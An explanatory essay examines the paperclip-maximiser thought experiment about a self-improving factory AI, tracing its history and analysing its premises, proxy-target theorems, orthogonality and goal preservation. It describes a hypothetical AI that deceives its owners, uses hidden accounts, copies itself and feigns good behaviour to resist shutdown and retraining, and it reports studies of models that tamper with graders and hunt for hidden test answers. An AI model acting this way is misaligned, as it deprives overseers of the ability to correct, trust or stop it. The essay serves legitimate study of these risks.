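# Could a self-improving AI with a narrow industrial goal escape human control?

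## The thought experiment and the steps it depends on

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that pursues one trivial industrial goal and is far more capable than the people who set it. Philosophers and computer scientists use it to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI. The AI causes harm by pursuing its goal without regard for anything the goal leaves out, not through malice or malfunction.

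The example is more than twenty years old, and for much of that time many observers thought it fanciful. Interest revived after July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. National Law Review, a legal news service, now calls the scenario harder to dismiss. Most versions are two or three sentences long and leave out many of the steps between the instruction and the catastrophe. The version below is longer and more closely follows how a factory works.

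### The story of the plant AI

Suppose a company installs an AI system, the plant AI, to run its paperclip factory, which has 200 workers. The plant AI schedules the wire-bending machines, orders steel, sets the shifts and sells the output. Its only instruction from the owners is to maximise the number of clips made.

The results are good for some months. The plant AI works out that two of the machines jam less often at a lower speed, moves maintenance to the quiet hours, and finds a cheaper supplier of wire. Output rises, so the owners give the AI a larger budget and require fewer approvals.

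The plant AI then finds that its own forecasts and schedules are limiting production. It rewrites part of its software, rents extra computing time, tests the new version against the old one and keeps whichever makes more clips. The new version is better at running a factory and somewhat better at rewriting software, so the next revision comes sooner. After many rounds, it outperforms any engineer, trader or lawyer the company could hire.

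At that point, the plant AI has no reason to confine itself to the factory, because more steel, electricity and computing power mean more clips. It trades on financial markets, buys its suppliers, and acquires land and power stations. It persuades the owners when it needs their consent, and later uses accounts they do not know about. The 200 workers draw wages and need breaks, heating and safety guards that slow the machines down. Once robots can do the same jobs for less, the resources spent on each worker could produce more clips than the worker does, so the plant AI replaces them all. In the mild version of the story the workers receive redundancy payments, but in the extreme version the same reasoning applies to everyone, since people use land, energy and metal that could go into clips.

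In the thought experiment, somebody eventually tries to turn off the plant's AI. The AI judges plans only by how many clips they produce, and it would make none after a shutdown, so it has prepared to resist. It has copied itself to computers elsewhere and behaved well until it could resist successfully, after which nobody can stop it.

None of this requires the plant AI to have feelings. Saying that it "wants" clips is shorthand for saying that it chooses whichever action it expects to produce the most clips. Making clips is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Steel, money, computing power and its own continued operation are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they lead to clips.

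### Where the story came from

The part about self-improvement is the oldest. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, gave talks on thinking machines in 1962 and 1963. He finished a first draft of the resulting paper in April 1963, according to the author's note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

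The first inference is stronger than the second. A machine better than people at every intellectual task would, almost by definition, also be better at designing machines. But a series of better designs need not amount to an explosion, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last. Good also started from a machine that already outperforms everyone, without showing how anyone could build the first one.

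Good saw the problem of control. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough to tell us how to ...". Bostrom's 2014 book quotes this condition, but some collections of Good's sayings leave it out. Despite this concern, Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

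Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, is credited with the other half, in which a harmless task leads to a seizure of resources. In his example, a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, might take over all the resources of the Earth to build more powerful computers. The attribution is uncertain. Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, says only that the idea, in slightly different words, "possibly originates" with him. Minsky's machine has a single question to answer rather than a quantity to maximise, but the number of computers it could use still has no obvious limit, because more computing keeps raising the chance of an answer.

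Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentioned paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them that year in an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He first used paperclips to illustrate that such a mind need not have human motives. Its sole goal could be something as arbitrary as making as many paperclips as possible, and it could resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used them to illustrate an accident in which a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in the goal system, and the superintelligence turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Like Good, Bostrom did not conclude that people should hold back. He thought that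 building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably keep the overall risk lowest.

In the 2003 paper, factories appear only at the end of the story. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the industrial opening, in which an AI "designed to manage production in a factory" is given the final goal of maximising the manufacture of paperclips. It then converts the Earth, followed by ever larger parts of the observable universe, into clips. Bostrom classed this as "infrastructure profusion", his name for a failure in which an AI turns most of what it can reach into equipment for a modest-looking goal. He denied that a fixed quota of clips would by itself prevent it.

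The 2003 version is about what an existing superintelligence would do with a silly goal. An industrial version starts with factory software, so it must also explain how that software became a superintelligence. Bostrom's sentence about the factory doesn't explain this, and it didn't have to, because the chapter is about an AI that already has a decisive advantage over everyone else. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, noted in *Superintelligence 12* that failures of this type presuppose a great deal of success, because somebody must already have built an unprecedentedly competent agent.

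Retellings have tended to obscure the gap. John Walker, a programmer who reviewed the book for his site Fourmilab in 2014, imagined a clip factory that installs a high-end computer system for design, manufacturing, purchasing and distribution. The system "makes the leap to superintelligence" before any other because it understands that superintelligence would serve its goals. Walker gives it a motive but doesn't explain how it makes the leap. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, from the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, a machine realises it could get more clips if it were smarter and then sets about improving its own algorithm. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a profile of Bostrom, adds both the factory and the self-improvement to its account of the 2003 paper.

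Frank Lantz's computer game *Paperclips*, which Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* traces to Bostrom's thought experiment, comes closer than most written accounts to showing the story's intermediate steps. The player begins by clicking a button to make one clip at a time. Sales pay for automation, a trading program then earns money faster than the clips do, and self-copying space probes appear only much later. A human player makes the decisions throughout, so the game cannot show that factory software would find this route on its own.

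### The main terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a more capable version or successor, which then does the same. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains the word "recursive" with a family tree. You can find your ancestors by asking who your parents are, then asking the same question about each answer. In recursive self-improvement, the repeated step is an AI making a better AI. Some define the term more strictly. The AI company Anthropic, quoted in the article, uses it to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Under the looser definition, human engineers may still do much of the work.

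An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists use the term only for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Recursive self-improvement could continue for decades without an explosion if each generation were only slightly better than the last and took as long to build. Writers who expect an explosion disagree widely about its speed. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, while Walker writes of "seconds to hours" in a review.

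Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop what an AI system does. An AI can cause harm without loss of control. For example, a factory AI might speed up a machine and injure a worker while the shift manager can still cut the power. In the paperclip story, loss of control would begin when the off switch stops working, well before the end, while most of the Earth is still intact.

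The word "narrow" can describe a goal or a capability. A narrow goal counts only one thing, however wide the abilities of the system pursuing it, while a narrow capability is skill in only one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a narrow capability because it could only play chess. The plant AI at the end of its story has a narrow goal and a very wide capability, since it can trade, write software, argue and design robots, all for the sake of one number. Saying that a system "only makes paperclips" describes its goal, not its abilities, and the danger in the story depends on the abilities growing while the goal stays narrow.

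### The seven premises

Taken apart, the industrial version rests on seven claims.

1. The target omits things that people need. A count of clips is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for everything the owners care about, and it has no entry for wages, clean air or anybody's life.
2. The system keeps the target. As the plant AI becomes able to understand what its owners really meant, it goes on maximising clips anyway.
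3. Self-improvement compounds. Each gain in ability helps to produce further gains, enough of them to carry a system far past human level.
4. The plant AI can enter that process. It has, or can get, the research skill, the computing power and the access to its own software that the work requires.
5. Resources and survival serve the target. More steel, money and computing power mean more clips, and so does staying switched on.
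6. People become dispensable. The plant AI reaches a point at which it can make clips, and maintain everything that makes them, without human labour.
7. Nobody can stop it. Owners, engineers, rival firms, police and armies all fail, or notice too late.

Bostrom's original argument depends on fewer claims. The philosopher John Danaher reconstructed it in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In his version, the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all other minds, high intelligence has no necessary connection with benevolence, and almost any final goal gives a reason to acquire resources without limit. The final premise is that humans consist of usable resources or rely on them, and together the premises imply that the superintelligence threatens humans. They correspond fairly closely to claims 2, 5, 6 and 7. None corresponds to claims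 3 and 4, because the argument assumes a superintelligence from the start.

The full story needs all seven steps. Without compounding self-improvement, or without access to it, the plant AI would be like an ordinary factory manager with bad instructions. It might order far too much wire and run the machines dangerously fast until somebody replaced it. If it still depended on human maintenance crews, its target would give it a reason to keep them alive and working. And if the off switch worked, the result would be an industrial accident that people could stop and investigate.

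A small calculation shows what this does to the odds. Suppose someone finds every step quite likely and gives each one 80%. The percentages here are invented for illustration, and each is conditional: the figure for step 4 is the probability that the plant AI can enter the process, given that steps 1 to 3 already hold. The probability of the whole story is then the product of the seven figures,

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21,

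or about 21%. A second person agrees on six of the steps but gives only 10% to the idea that factory software could join in AI research. That person arrives at about 3%. A third gives every step 95% and gets about 70%. So two people can agree on nearly everything and still differ by a factor of eight, and a gap of fifteen points that looks mild at any one step more than triples the answer when it recurs at all seven.

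Sceptics have long argued that the scenario depends on many steps all happening. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) argues that catastrophe is easy to imagine but that a lot has to go consistently wrong for it to happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Grace quotes, has written of a "chain of probabilities that would have to multiply out", although he was describing a human evil genius who deliberately builds a robot army. He objects to fears about AI itself on different grounds, arguing that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate.

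The conditional wording matters most near the end of the list. People could plainly stop a factory's scheduling software today, but step 7 concerns a system that has already surpassed every human expert, holds a fortune and runs on computers in many places, so a high figure is hard to avoid. That figure may also tell us very little. Zittrain mentions the sceptics' worry that once a superintelligence can outwit people "by definition", the premises may assume the conclusion. In that case, the real disagreement is about an earlier question, whether anything like that system could develop from a factory.

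The 21% would cover only this route to losing control of AI, not the overall chance of it happening. An Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximiser describes another route, which doesn't involve an intelligence explosion. In that account, society hands more and more of its work to machines, and the first AI of borderline general ability takes over the rest through some fairly specialised trick. Someone who rejects step 3 has good reason to doubt the story of the plant AI, but would still have to consider this other route.

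## How a production target can leave out what people need

In its early months, the plant AI has to decide whether to keep a safety guard that slows a wire-cutting machine by about 3%. Without the guard, the machine makes more clips but occasionally injures its operator. A human manager with the same target would probably hesitate to remove the guard. The plant AI compares how many clips the machine would make with and without it, and an injury affects that comparison only through the minutes lost while another worker takes over.

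Leaving something out of a target is often harmless. A clip count also ignores the colour of the factory walls, but the walls stay as they are because repainting them would produce no clips. An omission becomes a problem when the omitted thing takes up a resource that could be used to make more clips, as the guard takes up machine time.

### The formal result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this kind of omission becomes harmful. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a target that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but each uses up some of a limited pool of resources. The robot changes the world bit by bit, in any way that raises its score on the target, and continues as far as the resources allow.

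Their first theorem is that if this process settles down at all, every attribute missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level. This is because, if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

The lowest possible level may be quite tolerable, but the second theorem shows when the outcome is bad. For any level of well-being, however miserable, the optimisation eventually takes the person down to that level or below it if even one missing attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the target mentions and however the robot goes about its work, provided that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Subject to some technical conditions, that requirement is met whenever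 each attribute matters less, per unit of budget, the more of it there already is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the target covers only revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it started. The same happens when the target covers any other pair of these attributes.

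### Ninety units of resources

The factory gives a version that a reader can check by hand. Suppose the plant AI has 90 units of resources to divide among output, worker safety and the local environment. The true value to people is

ln(output) + ln(safety) + ln(environment),

where ln is the natural logarithm, which climbs ever more slowly as a quantity grows and drops without limit as the quantity approaches zero. The plant AI counts only output. At the start, 20 of the 90 units are idle.

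| Output | Safety | Environment | Idle | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 9.10 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 10.20 |
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 9.51 |
| 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 7.60 |

In the first step, the plant AI puts the idle units to work. Output triples without taking anything from safety or the environment, and true value reaches the highest point that 90 units allow. After that, every extra unit of output must come from safety or the environment. At (60, 15, 15), moving one more unit from safety to output adds about 0.017 to the value of output and takes about 0.069 from the value of safety. The plant AI makes the move anyway because only the gain counts toward its target. If the owners watch only output, they see it rise continually from 10 to 80.

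The fall in true value depends on several assumptions, and removing any one of them can prevent it. One is that resources are limited. If the plant AI could bring in 50 units that nobody else needed, it could raise output to 80 while safety and the environment stayed at 30, and true value would be 11.18. Another is that each additional unit matters less than the one before. If true value were just the sum of the three amounts, it would rise from 70 to 90 in the first step and then stay there, however the plant AI moved units among the three. The recommendation example does use a plain sum, but there each extra unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last, which has the same effect. The fall also requires that safety and the environment can drop very low, and that the plant AI keeps going after output reaches 30.

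The table also omits the contribution that safety makes to output in most factories. A serious accident halts the line, so as long as the plant needs its workers, an AI that aims only to make clips still has a reason to prevent some accidents.

Suppose instead that the law requires at least 20 units for safety and the plant AI cannot break it. The workers keep their 20 units, and the plant AI takes the units it needs from the environment. True value is 8.78 at (65, 20, 5) and 7.23 at (69, 20, 1). It falls below its starting level at an output of about 63, rather than 67 without the law, because the environment now bears the whole loss. A second minimum of 20 units for the environment would stop the plant AI at (50, 20, 20), where true value is 9.90, which is below the best possible 10.20 but above the starting level. So minimums can work if lawmakers cover everything that matters and the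 AI treats the law as a fixed limit. If the AI treats a fine as one more cost, the minimum holds only while the fine exceeds the profit from breaking the law.

How much the theorem adds to common sense is debatable. In the reviews published on the NeurIPS machine-learning conference's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer complained that the results depend heavily on the assumptions and that several restate simple intuitions. Another welcomed a proof of computer scientist Stuart Russell's informal claim that a system optimising some of the variables in a problem will often push the rest to extremes. A third rejected the set-up, arguing that engineers design AI for specific, limited tasks and test each objective before they rely on it. That objection is weaker now that companies sell general-purpose agents, but the point about testing still applies.

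Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) divides it into four forms that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation. In the regressional form, the mildest, picking the machine with the best week on record gains less than expected because that record was partly luck. In the causal form, an AI increases something that merely accompanies high output, such as overtime, and output doesn't rise. In the extremal form, which is closest to the 90-unit example, the link between the target and what people value holds over the normal range but breaks outside it. In the adversarial form, something else with its own aim games the measure, as a supervisor might by reporting rejects as finished clips. A trial run at low power would catch the early forms but could easily miss the later ones, so testing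 is less reassuring about them.

### Repairs to the target

The most direct fix is for the owners to add safety and the environment to the formula. With the right weights, this solves the problem in the example, but in practice they may forget things. Yudkowsky, quoted by IEET, compares a goal that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of ten digits right. The comparison overstates the case a little, because leaving something out does no harm if that thing doesn't compete for resources or can't fall below a high minimum.

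The owners may also add the wrong things to the target. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives slight credit to a means as though it were an end. In the factory, suppose a large order is worth 100 points, and the owners add 5 points for each day the warehouse is full of wire, because large orders need wire. Filling an order empties the warehouse, and restocking it takes 50 days. An AI that fills orders averages about 2 points a day, while one that keeps the warehouse full and never makes a clip gets 5. A bonus worth a twentieth of an order is enough for the AI to score higher by making nothing. The paper's mathematical result concerns one constructed example.

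A plant AI told to make exactly one million clips, rather than as many as possible, might still keep working after it has made them. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that a sensible agent never becomes completely certain that it has met its quota, because its evidence comes from cameras and counters that could be wrong. If the AI is 99.9% sure, a recount might make it 99.99% sure, and recounting beats stopping because nothing else has any value under the quota. It would then install better cameras, and later build a huge computer to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. If the quota were "at least one million", it would also keep making spares. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* grants that the benefit of each further test shrinks steeply, but the agent carries on as long as no other action scores higher. The philosopher Gallow gives the idea some general support in *Instrumental Divergence*,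 where he finds that even agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less to chance.

However, Bostrom's argument works only if recounting doesn't reduce the plant AI's payoff. Suppose each recount reduces it by 0.0005 of the value of success. The first recount is worth making because it raises the probability of success by 0.0009. The second would raise it by only about 0.00009, so the AI stops after the first. A deadline also helps. If the order is for one million clips by midnight on Friday, nothing done on Saturday can affect whether the plant met it, although the AI might still take extreme precautions until then. A quota that repeats every year gives the AI another reason for restraint, because seizing the neighbours' land to recount this year's clips could provoke them into stopping next year's production. This reason applies only while the neighbours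 are able to stop production.

Bostrom also considered a satisficing AI, which accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. He objected that nothing guarantees the AI will choose a plan that people would find natural. Running the machines for a month and taking over the steel industry would both meet that threshold, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the modest plan unless something else in its design favours it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes a related point mathematically. If one set of outcomes contains many copies of another, then for most possible goals a satisficer is more likely to end up in the larger set, much as a maximiser is.

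In a more careful version, quantilisation, the designer starts with a collection of plans that seems trustworthy, such as those human managers would propose, ranks them by expected output, and has the AI pick at random from the top 10%. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original collection. If one plan in 1,000 would be disastrous, the AI picks such a plan at most 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser would pick it every time if it had the highest score. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and leaves open where a trusted collection of plans would come from. The risk also grows with repetition. A 1% risk on each of 100 independent decisions gives about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Lost performance is also a commercial problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),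 from Google DeepMind, expects that making an AI optimise less hard across the board would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

Designers could instead restrict side effects. The strictest version, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, requires the AI to leave everything outside its target exactly as it was. Starting from (10, 30, 30), the plant AI would use the 20 idle units and stop at (30, 30, 30), which happens to be the best allocation. But the rule requires a way to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down, and it gives odd results in a world that changes on its own. One of the NeurIPS reviewers gave the example of an AI that keeps cutting a growing tree because it must hold the tree at its present height. The rule would also prevent the AI from making a dangerous factory safer.

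The last obvious repair is to make the AI check in with a person regularly. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person sees the state of the world at each check-in and then gives the robot a new target, keeps the old one or switches it off. If the robot might do anything between check-ins, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the check-ins, the person can have it work on whatever matters most at the moment. When output, safety and the environment are at (10, 30, 30), the plant's owners should have the AI raise output, because one more unit of output is worth about three times as much as one more unit of either of the others. At (30, 30, 30) the three are worth the same, and the owners should stop the AI. If they are a little late and it has already moved on to (35, 27.5, 27.5), they lose only 0.02 in utility. If it can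 get to (80, 5, 5) before they next look, they lose 2.6.

Changing the target over time is a more promising repair than a quota, because the owners don't have to foresee everything on the first day. But they must know what people care about most, and a reviewer objected that anyone who fully knew that could write it into the target. With three items, the owners need only notice which is scarcest, but a real town has far more than three. The owners must also remain able to change the target, which a capable AI might prevent.

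Researchers have tried something similar on language models. Ordinary training can reward a model for the eventual results of a long plan, even if it got them by a trick. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes work by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained agents only on a short horizon and used an overseer's approval in place of later results. Their agents avoided reward hacks that take several steps to set up. The method relies on an overseer who can recognise a good step without seeing how it turns out.

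### Common sense and what training rewards

The argument so far treats the target as a formula, but the owners would give a modern language model a request in English. A model that can interpret "paperclip" can also infer that a factory owner doesn't want injured workers. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if an AI cannot understand the second half of that instruction, there is no reason to think it can understand the first.

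Bostrom answered a simpler form of this objection. The AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", he wrote, but its final goal would be what the programmers wrote down, so their intentions would matter to it only as a means to that goal. His answer assumes a written goal that is separate from the system's understanding of language. A language model has no separately written goal. Its grasp of an instruction and its inclination to follow it both come from training, so the objection is stronger against today's systems than against the ones Bostrom imagined in 2014.

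*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that contracts between people never cover every case. Outside structures fill the gaps, and an employee told to "maximise output" assumes without asking that the law and ordinary decency still apply. The paper proposes that AI researchers try to reproduce this ability to fill in what instructions leave out. Language models may have learned a good deal of it from human text.

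Some evidence suggests that current AI models can recognise limits that a production target leaves unstated. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) asked Google's Gemini which actions were acceptable in situations that AIs and robots face in 824 works of science fiction and popular science. One question put the model in the position of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Working with a written set of principles, it accepted answers such as stopping to ask its creators for clarification, and rejected maximising clips regardless of the consequences. Over the whole test, the fictional machines' decisions agreed with human judgements 21.2% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the model without the principles and 95.8% with them.

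One weakness of the test as evidence about factories is that the question mentions turning humans into paperclips, so the model doesn't have to identify the danger. The model also only has to choose an answer, and the wrong one wouldn't earn it a higher score. The good behaviour was fragile too. Under a hostile prompt, the model's agreement fell to 23.3% without the principles, but adding them raised it to 92.3%.

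The main reply to the common-sense objection is that developers do use a formula, but earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For coding tasks, the score usually comes from a set of software tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing working software, just as the clip count is a proxy for running a good factory. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing the task. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which models train on the verdicts of a leaky evaluator, while a strict evaluator that has no influence on training checks the same programs. A program that passes the leaky evaluator but fails the strict one has satisfied the proxy without doing the task.

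Reward hacking also occurs in the best commercial models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that grades the work. Reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more hacking. In 72% of the hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the shortcut, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving, so most were not accidental. Simple changes to close the loopholes cut the hacking rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative drop of 87.7%, implying a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%), and the models completed as many tasks as before. But some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

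Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found the same dependence on difficulty. Gui gave coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history, then in the underlying storage, and then across the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. This is compatible with the benchmark's result, since closing loopholes makes cheating fail but doesn't necessarily stop models from trying. Gui regards the behaviour as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answer did leak, not as a sign of intelligence.

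Safety training seems to reduce reward hacking without removing the ability that makes it possible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models can predict what a flawed evaluator will accept. In its test environment, only models that had developed this ability visibly hacked the evaluator. Training models to follow instructions seemed to strengthen the ability, while safety behaviour partly kept models from using it to hack.

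The common-sense objection is right that models can understand what a programmer wants, but that doesn't guarantee they will do it. They sometimes pursue the score instead, especially when the honest route is hard. It is less clear how far this supports the story of the plant AI. The experiments involve tests and files, not decisions that could harm workers or rivers, and the shortcuts mostly save effort. An AI with the same habit might find it easiest to tamper with the clip counter, which would use no steel. Bostrom thought that even an AI in control of its own reward signal would take every resource it could to keep the signal at its maximum. But that would require a lasting goal and long-range planning, and a habit of looking for leaked answers is not evidence of either.

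## Whether a very capable system would keep a trivial goal

The second of the seven claims is that the plant AI would keep making paperclips even after it became very capable. By the end of its story, it can negotiate with governments and design its own robots, and it could explain better than its owners why a world full of paperclips would be worthless. Many people who hear the story assume that a machine that clever would have found a better goal by then.

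### Intelligence and final goals

That claim usually rests on the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. On that definition, the thesis is fairly easy to accept. The plant AI's search for the best plan works the same way whether it ranks plans by clips made or by malaria cases prevented, and a better search finds better plans for either goal.

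Bostrom hedged the thesis to allow for some odd cases. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The plant AI's owners can't rely on these exceptions, because maximizing a count of clips is a very simple goal.

A traditional objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right, and that the discovery would move it to act. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the objection fails. Bostrom's thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh any motivation from moral beliefs, or a system might plan brilliantly without ever forming such beliefs. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future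 pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

A mind that could exist isn't necessarily one that people are likely to build. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that such minds are possible but then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar objection in his 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that thermodynamics allows in principle for your head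 to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody spends much time worrying about it. He added that the AI systems people build won't be random picks from the space of all possible minds, because people will design, teach and work with them.

This is a good answer to the argument that AI will probably be indifferent to people because a random mind would be. It is a weaker answer to the story of the plant AI, whose owners ask for clips on purpose. In that case, it is an open question whether telling a system to maximise clips, or rewarding it for making them, gives it clips as its final goal.

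### Why the plant AI would turn down a better goal

Suppose it does have that goal, and an engineer offers to replace it with the welfare of the town. The plant AI hasn't changed yet, so it can only judge the new goal by the number of clips that would result. It forecasts that with its present goal it will make 900 million clips over the next ten years. With the new goal, it would spend much of its money on schools and hospitals and make only 200 million. So it refuses, and if it expects the engineer to go ahead anyway, it has a reason to try to stop the engineer.

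Greater intelligence doesn't weaken this reasoning. A more capable plant AI would understand the engineer's case in more detail, but it would also forecast more accurately how many clips would be lost. Bostrom calls the instrumental goal of preserving one's final goals "goal-content integrity", and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. If the plant AI were shut down and an exact copy took over, few clips would be lost, but if an upgrade left it running with a different goal, most of the clips would never be made. The argument applies only to final goals. The plant AI would drop an instrumental goal, such as buying steel from a particular mill, as soon as a cheaper mill opened.

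An AI might sometimes change even its final goals. If trading partners could inspect the plant AI's goals, it might win better contracts by coming to value its promises for their own sake. It might also delete part of its goal that takes up more storage than it is ever likely to be worth. In both cases, the plant AI approves the change because it expects more clips as a result. The argument for goal preservation also establishes only a tendency. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gallow, studying agents with randomly selected desires, found a bias towards preserving those desires but no guarantee that agents would do so.

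### Whether it could reason its way out

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that the case for AI risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, refers to general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, refers to instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense but deny that the two can be combined.

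Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays the board game Go. Existing programs play far better than people and threaten nobody, because they consider only moves on the board. A dangerous program would have to think about the world beyond the board. It might notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about such things couldn't also ask whether some things matter more than winning at Go. People do this, and sometimes change their goals as a result. Müller and Cannon therefore doubt that the plant AI could become uncontrollable without being able to reflect on its goal, and they see no reason to expect an AI with that ability to keep the goal of making clips. They concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed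 or used it badly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise people would still outperform it at something. But he distinguishes considering a claim from accepting it. The plant AI could consider the claim that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer clips", it may conclude that the claim is false. If "bad" means "reduces happiness", it will agree that the claim is true and carry on, because happiness was never its goal.

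This reply answers the objection that the line between bribery and ethics is arbitrary. The Go program thinks about banks because a bribe would help it win, but thinking about whether winning matters would not, so it has no comparable reason to act on the answer. An AI can therefore consider a very wide range of facts about the world and still use them all to pursue one narrow goal.

Häggström accepts that such an AI would sometimes change its goal. In one of his examples, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across, but offers to build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> clips if the maximiser adopts the captor's goal. The maximiser agrees because this will result in more clips. People with enough leverage over the plant AI might be able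 to strike a similar bargain, but only while they had that leverage.

The reply is weaker on whether goals of this kind exist. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow goal and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which was the point in dispute.

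He also allows that his argument could fail because of moral truth, though he is sceptical that it will. Three contested philosophical claims would all have to hold: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that whoever discovers them must act on them. Even then, people might not be safe. If the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have reason to replace human brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

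According to Häggström, people revise their goals because most of them don't know exactly what they want. That may be right, but it limits his argument to machines with a clear final goal. A machine that learned its goals from human examples might be as confused about them as people are.

### Goals that a system has to learn

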